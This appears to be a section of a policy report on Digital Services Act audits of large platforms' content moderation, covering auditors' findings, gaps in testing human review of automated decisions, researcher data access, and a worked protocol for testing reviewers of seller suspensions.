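Most auditors followed a general standard called ISAE 3000. Solarova and colleagues list its techniques, which come from financial auditing: inspecting documents, observing a procedure, questioning people, asking third parties for confirmation and independently repeating a procedure. Repeating a procedure can expose errors that a document check would miss. For example, Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to the fashion marketplace's data and got different numbers from those in its published transparency report.

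The following findings come from Zornetta's review of the first audits:

| Service and auditor | What the auditor examined | What it found | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, FTI Consulting | Moderators' qualifications and language skills | X "declined to engage in a live discussion" of them | Negative |
| X, FTI Consulting | Figures on automated moderation | No error rates or safeguards in the report | Negative |
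| Facebook, EY | Figures on moderators | No accuracy by language, and miscalculations that Meta itself reported | Partly compliant |
| LinkedIn, Deloitte | How staff produced the transparency report | No list of the steps or systems involved | None |
| Booking.com, Deloitte | Figures on moderators | No qualifications, and no accuracy rates for five languages | Negative |
| YouTube, EY | Dates of entries in the Transparency Database | 14% missed YouTube's own four-day target | Partly compliant |

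Some of these failures are serious. Deloitte considered Booking.com's omissions important enough to stop further testing of that duty. But almost all the findings concern what platforms reported about their reviewers, and none of the tests in the table measured whether reviewers noticed the software's mistakes.

#### Complaints

The gaps were largest on the questions users most needed answered. For Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on whether the complaint system was effective and easy to use, or whether users received proper statements of reasons. EY said Meta had cooperated fully, but argued that the Commission, which was investigating these duties, might hold contrary evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for leaving a duty unaudited because a regulator is investigating it, and argues that an audit matters most in those cases.

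The auditors' position is understandable, since the Commission could later contradict them and expose them to legal claims. But even with a disclaimer, EY could have followed 300 complaints from start to finish as a test, published the results and left the legal conclusion to the Commission.

X's first auditor was less cautious and listed all six paragraphs of the complaint rule among the audited duties, including the one that requires qualified staff to supervise decisions (X, 2024). KPMG, itself one of the auditors, reports that in the second round auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, especially on complaint handling. The number of negative opinions can't show whether platforms got worse at handling complaints or auditors became stricter.

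Some of the tests auditors described were very limited. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports a post, EY inspected "a submission" and saw that it had sent a confirmation. Holznagel contrasts this with the evaluation of an earlier German law on illegal posts, in which testers sent platforms many reports and observed how they responded.

#### Automated systems

In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems. One reason it gave was that algorithms may not always work as intended or with enough precision. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel calls this a "white flag", because those doubts are a reason to test an algorithm.

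The DSA sets no minimum accuracy for a classifier, so the auditors have no standard to apply. But a positive audit opinion on YouTube's moderation duties does not mean that anyone outside the company has tested its classifiers.

Auditors also missed contradictions between public records. FTI found that X had met its duty to send statements of reasons to the Transparency Database. But X's report listed 19,828 automated actions, and none of X's database entries mentioned automation. FTI seems to have checked that X sent entries, but not whether they matched the report.

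#### X's change of auditor

FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation, and hired another firm, BDO. BDO's report, published by X (2025), covers August 2024 to June 2025 and contains no conclusion on any duty that the Commission was investigating. As a result, there is no audit opinion on X's risk assessments for most of the year before the flood of Grok images.

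Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the rounds. Changing auditors is legal, and other EU audit rules require it from time to time. But Albert worries that a platform can replace a critical auditor with one it can expect to withhold judgment.

### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data from the largest services. Qualified researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, data security and the project's relevance to systemic risks. Detailed rules for the second route took effect in October 2025.

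The second route could matter a great deal for human review. Researchers cannot tell from public posts who read a complaint, but with internal data they might compare review times and reversals for Polish and German sellers. It is too early to judge what this route will yield. The studies that found contradictions between platforms' reports and their database entries, including Sekwenz and colleagues' study of Instagram, used files that anyone can download.

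The Commission has already fined X €120 million, in part for giving researchers insufficient access to public data, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*. The Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

FTI had reviewed X's internal processes and reached the opposite conclusion, that X gave researchers the required access to public data. EY gave no conclusion on this duty for Facebook, nor did KPMG for TikTok. FTI was the most critical of the first auditors, so its mistake probably had more to do with its method than with a wish to please X. A process for granting access can look adequate in documents even when researchers get no data through it. FTI could have tested this by asking 20 researchers what had happened to their applications.

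Researchers can also work without the platform's help. Solarova and colleagues propose simulated users, programs that behave like, for example, a 14-year-old or a 30-year-old and record what the platform shows them. They suggest using these to test whether platforms follow the ban on targeting advertisements at minors through profiling. Simulated users are particularly useful for studying ranking, which has no reviewer to interview and no log of individual decisions to sample. But design choices, such as how long the simulated users stay online, can change the conclusion, so researchers should repeat the test with several settings.

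### Who should do the checking

Regulators and outside evaluators could also check that the oversight happens, alongside paid auditors and researchers. Regulators can demand internal records, and AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

| Who checks | What they can see | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditors | Internal records and staff, once a year | Regular and covers every duty | The platform chooses and pays them |
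| Regulators | Whatever they lawfully demand | Can compel answers and impose fines | Slow, with many duties to enforce |
| Researchers | Public data, and some internal data after approval | Choose their own questions | Platforms can obstruct them |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work, if the company allows it | Present on ordinary days | Depend on the company's cooperation |

#### Regulators and embedded evaluators

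The European Commission can require a company to hand over documents, and it can inspect the company's offices and ask staff to explain how an algorithm works. In November 2025 it asked the online retailer Shein for internal documents on how it keeps illegal goods off its site, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A regulator could use the same power to ask for a year of review logs.

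These powers take time to produce results. In its review of the second audit round, KPMG counted 58 information requests under the DSA. Fifteen had led to investigations. Five of those investigations had led to preliminary findings, and three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. Albert adds that the Commission is more cautious because it expects a hostile reaction from some US companies and the US government. A regulator is therefore better suited to following up a suspicion than to checking every queue each year.

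A newer idea is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The proposal was a response to the speed of AI development, so these evaluators may not look at how a company's staff handle a suicidal user's conversation.

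Evaluators working inside a company would have an advantage over a yearly audit because they could see, week by week, what happens to the queue when half the team is ill. But the commitments are voluntary, so the company could ask them to leave. Evaluators who share an office with staff for a year may also start to sympathise with the people they are supposed to criticise. A fixed term, pay from an outside fund and a right to publish without the company's approval would reduce these risks.

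#### Dependence

Rotation is the usual remedy for an auditor's dependence on the platform, but X's case shows that changing auditors can make matters worse if the platform chooses the replacement. Solarova and colleagues mention publicly funded audit bodies and adversarial audits, in which the auditor works against the platform's wishes, as neglected alternatives. A simpler change would be for the regulator to assign the auditor while the platform keeps paying. The regulator might have few firms to choose from, since the DSA requires expertise in risk management, technology and the subject of the law. It could widen the choice by letting an accounting firm work with moderation specialists, which the audit rules already permit.

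#### Secrecy

Platforms must publish their audit reports but can remove confidential parts. The published parts are often vague, and Albert notes that researchers struggled to work out which methods and evidence the auditors had used. Seeded cases should stay secret because reviewers could learn to recognise them, but a report can still give the test's sample size, sampling method and pass mark. Readers could then see, for example, whether the test involved one case or 1,000.

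#### Users' privacy

The privacy objection to letting employees read chatbot conversations also applies to auditors. An auditor could read the full text on the company's own computers, with names hidden, and take away only the counts. The platform could let users who appeal tick a box to allow an outside check of their case. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, so these checks would be better for finding faults than for estimating how common they are.

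#### Reviewers who know they are being watched

A moderator who is being watched by an auditor will probably open the full conversation and read it twice, and the platform may bring in extra staff for the week of the visit. An auditor can reduce these effects by using logs from before the platform knew the audit date and by spreading seeded cases over several months. Staff should know to expect these tests but not when. If this keeps them alert all year, users benefit too. The platform should report results by team and not punish individuals for them, or reviewers will put their effort into spotting the tests.

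### A test for one type of decision

This protocol covers permanent suspensions of marketplace sellers for offering prohibited goods. In this example, software proposes each suspension and an employee must approve it.

1. Write down the claim and the pass marks before seeing any data. For example, an employee who reads the seller's language considers the listing and the seller's reply before each suspension. Reviewers catch at least 70% of the software's mistakes and wrongly reverse at most 5% of its correct proposals.
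2. Obtain the log of all proposed suspensions from the past six months, including those that reviewers rejected. Compare the number that took effect with the number of notices sent to sellers.
3. Draw 300 proposals at random. For each, check who made the entry, what the screen showed, how long the case was open and whether the reviewer reads the seller's language.
4. Ask two experts to judge the same 300 cases separately, without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. This gives an estimate of how often the software is wrong.
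5. Over two months, add copies of 200 mistaken and 1,000 correct proposals to the queue, in different languages and at all hours. Make sure that no answer can affect a real seller.
6. Interview ten randomly chosen reviewers without their managers. Ask each one to demonstrate how to reject a proposal and to describe the last time they did so.
7. Follow the complaints of suspended sellers who agree to take part. Record how long each answer takes and whether it deals with the seller's explanation.
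8. Publish the results with the sample sizes, and count any refusal by the platform as a failed step. Repeat the test when the platform changes the software, the rules or the hourly targets.

Suppose the experts find that 10% of the proposals are wrong. Reviewers catch 120 of the 200 seeded mistakes and wrongly reject 50 of the 1,000 correct proposals. They miss the 70% mark, since even the upper end of the margin is 67%. At these rates, out of every 1,000 proposals, they save 60 innocent sellers, let 40 others lose their accounts, and allow 45 sellers of prohibited goods to stay.

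Review therefore adds a net 15 correct decisions per 1,000, with a margin of error of about 14 even if the experts' 10% is exact. The auditor can conclude that review helps because the test included many correct proposals. With only 200 of them, the margin would have been about 28, and the auditor could not have said whether the reviewers made things better or worse.
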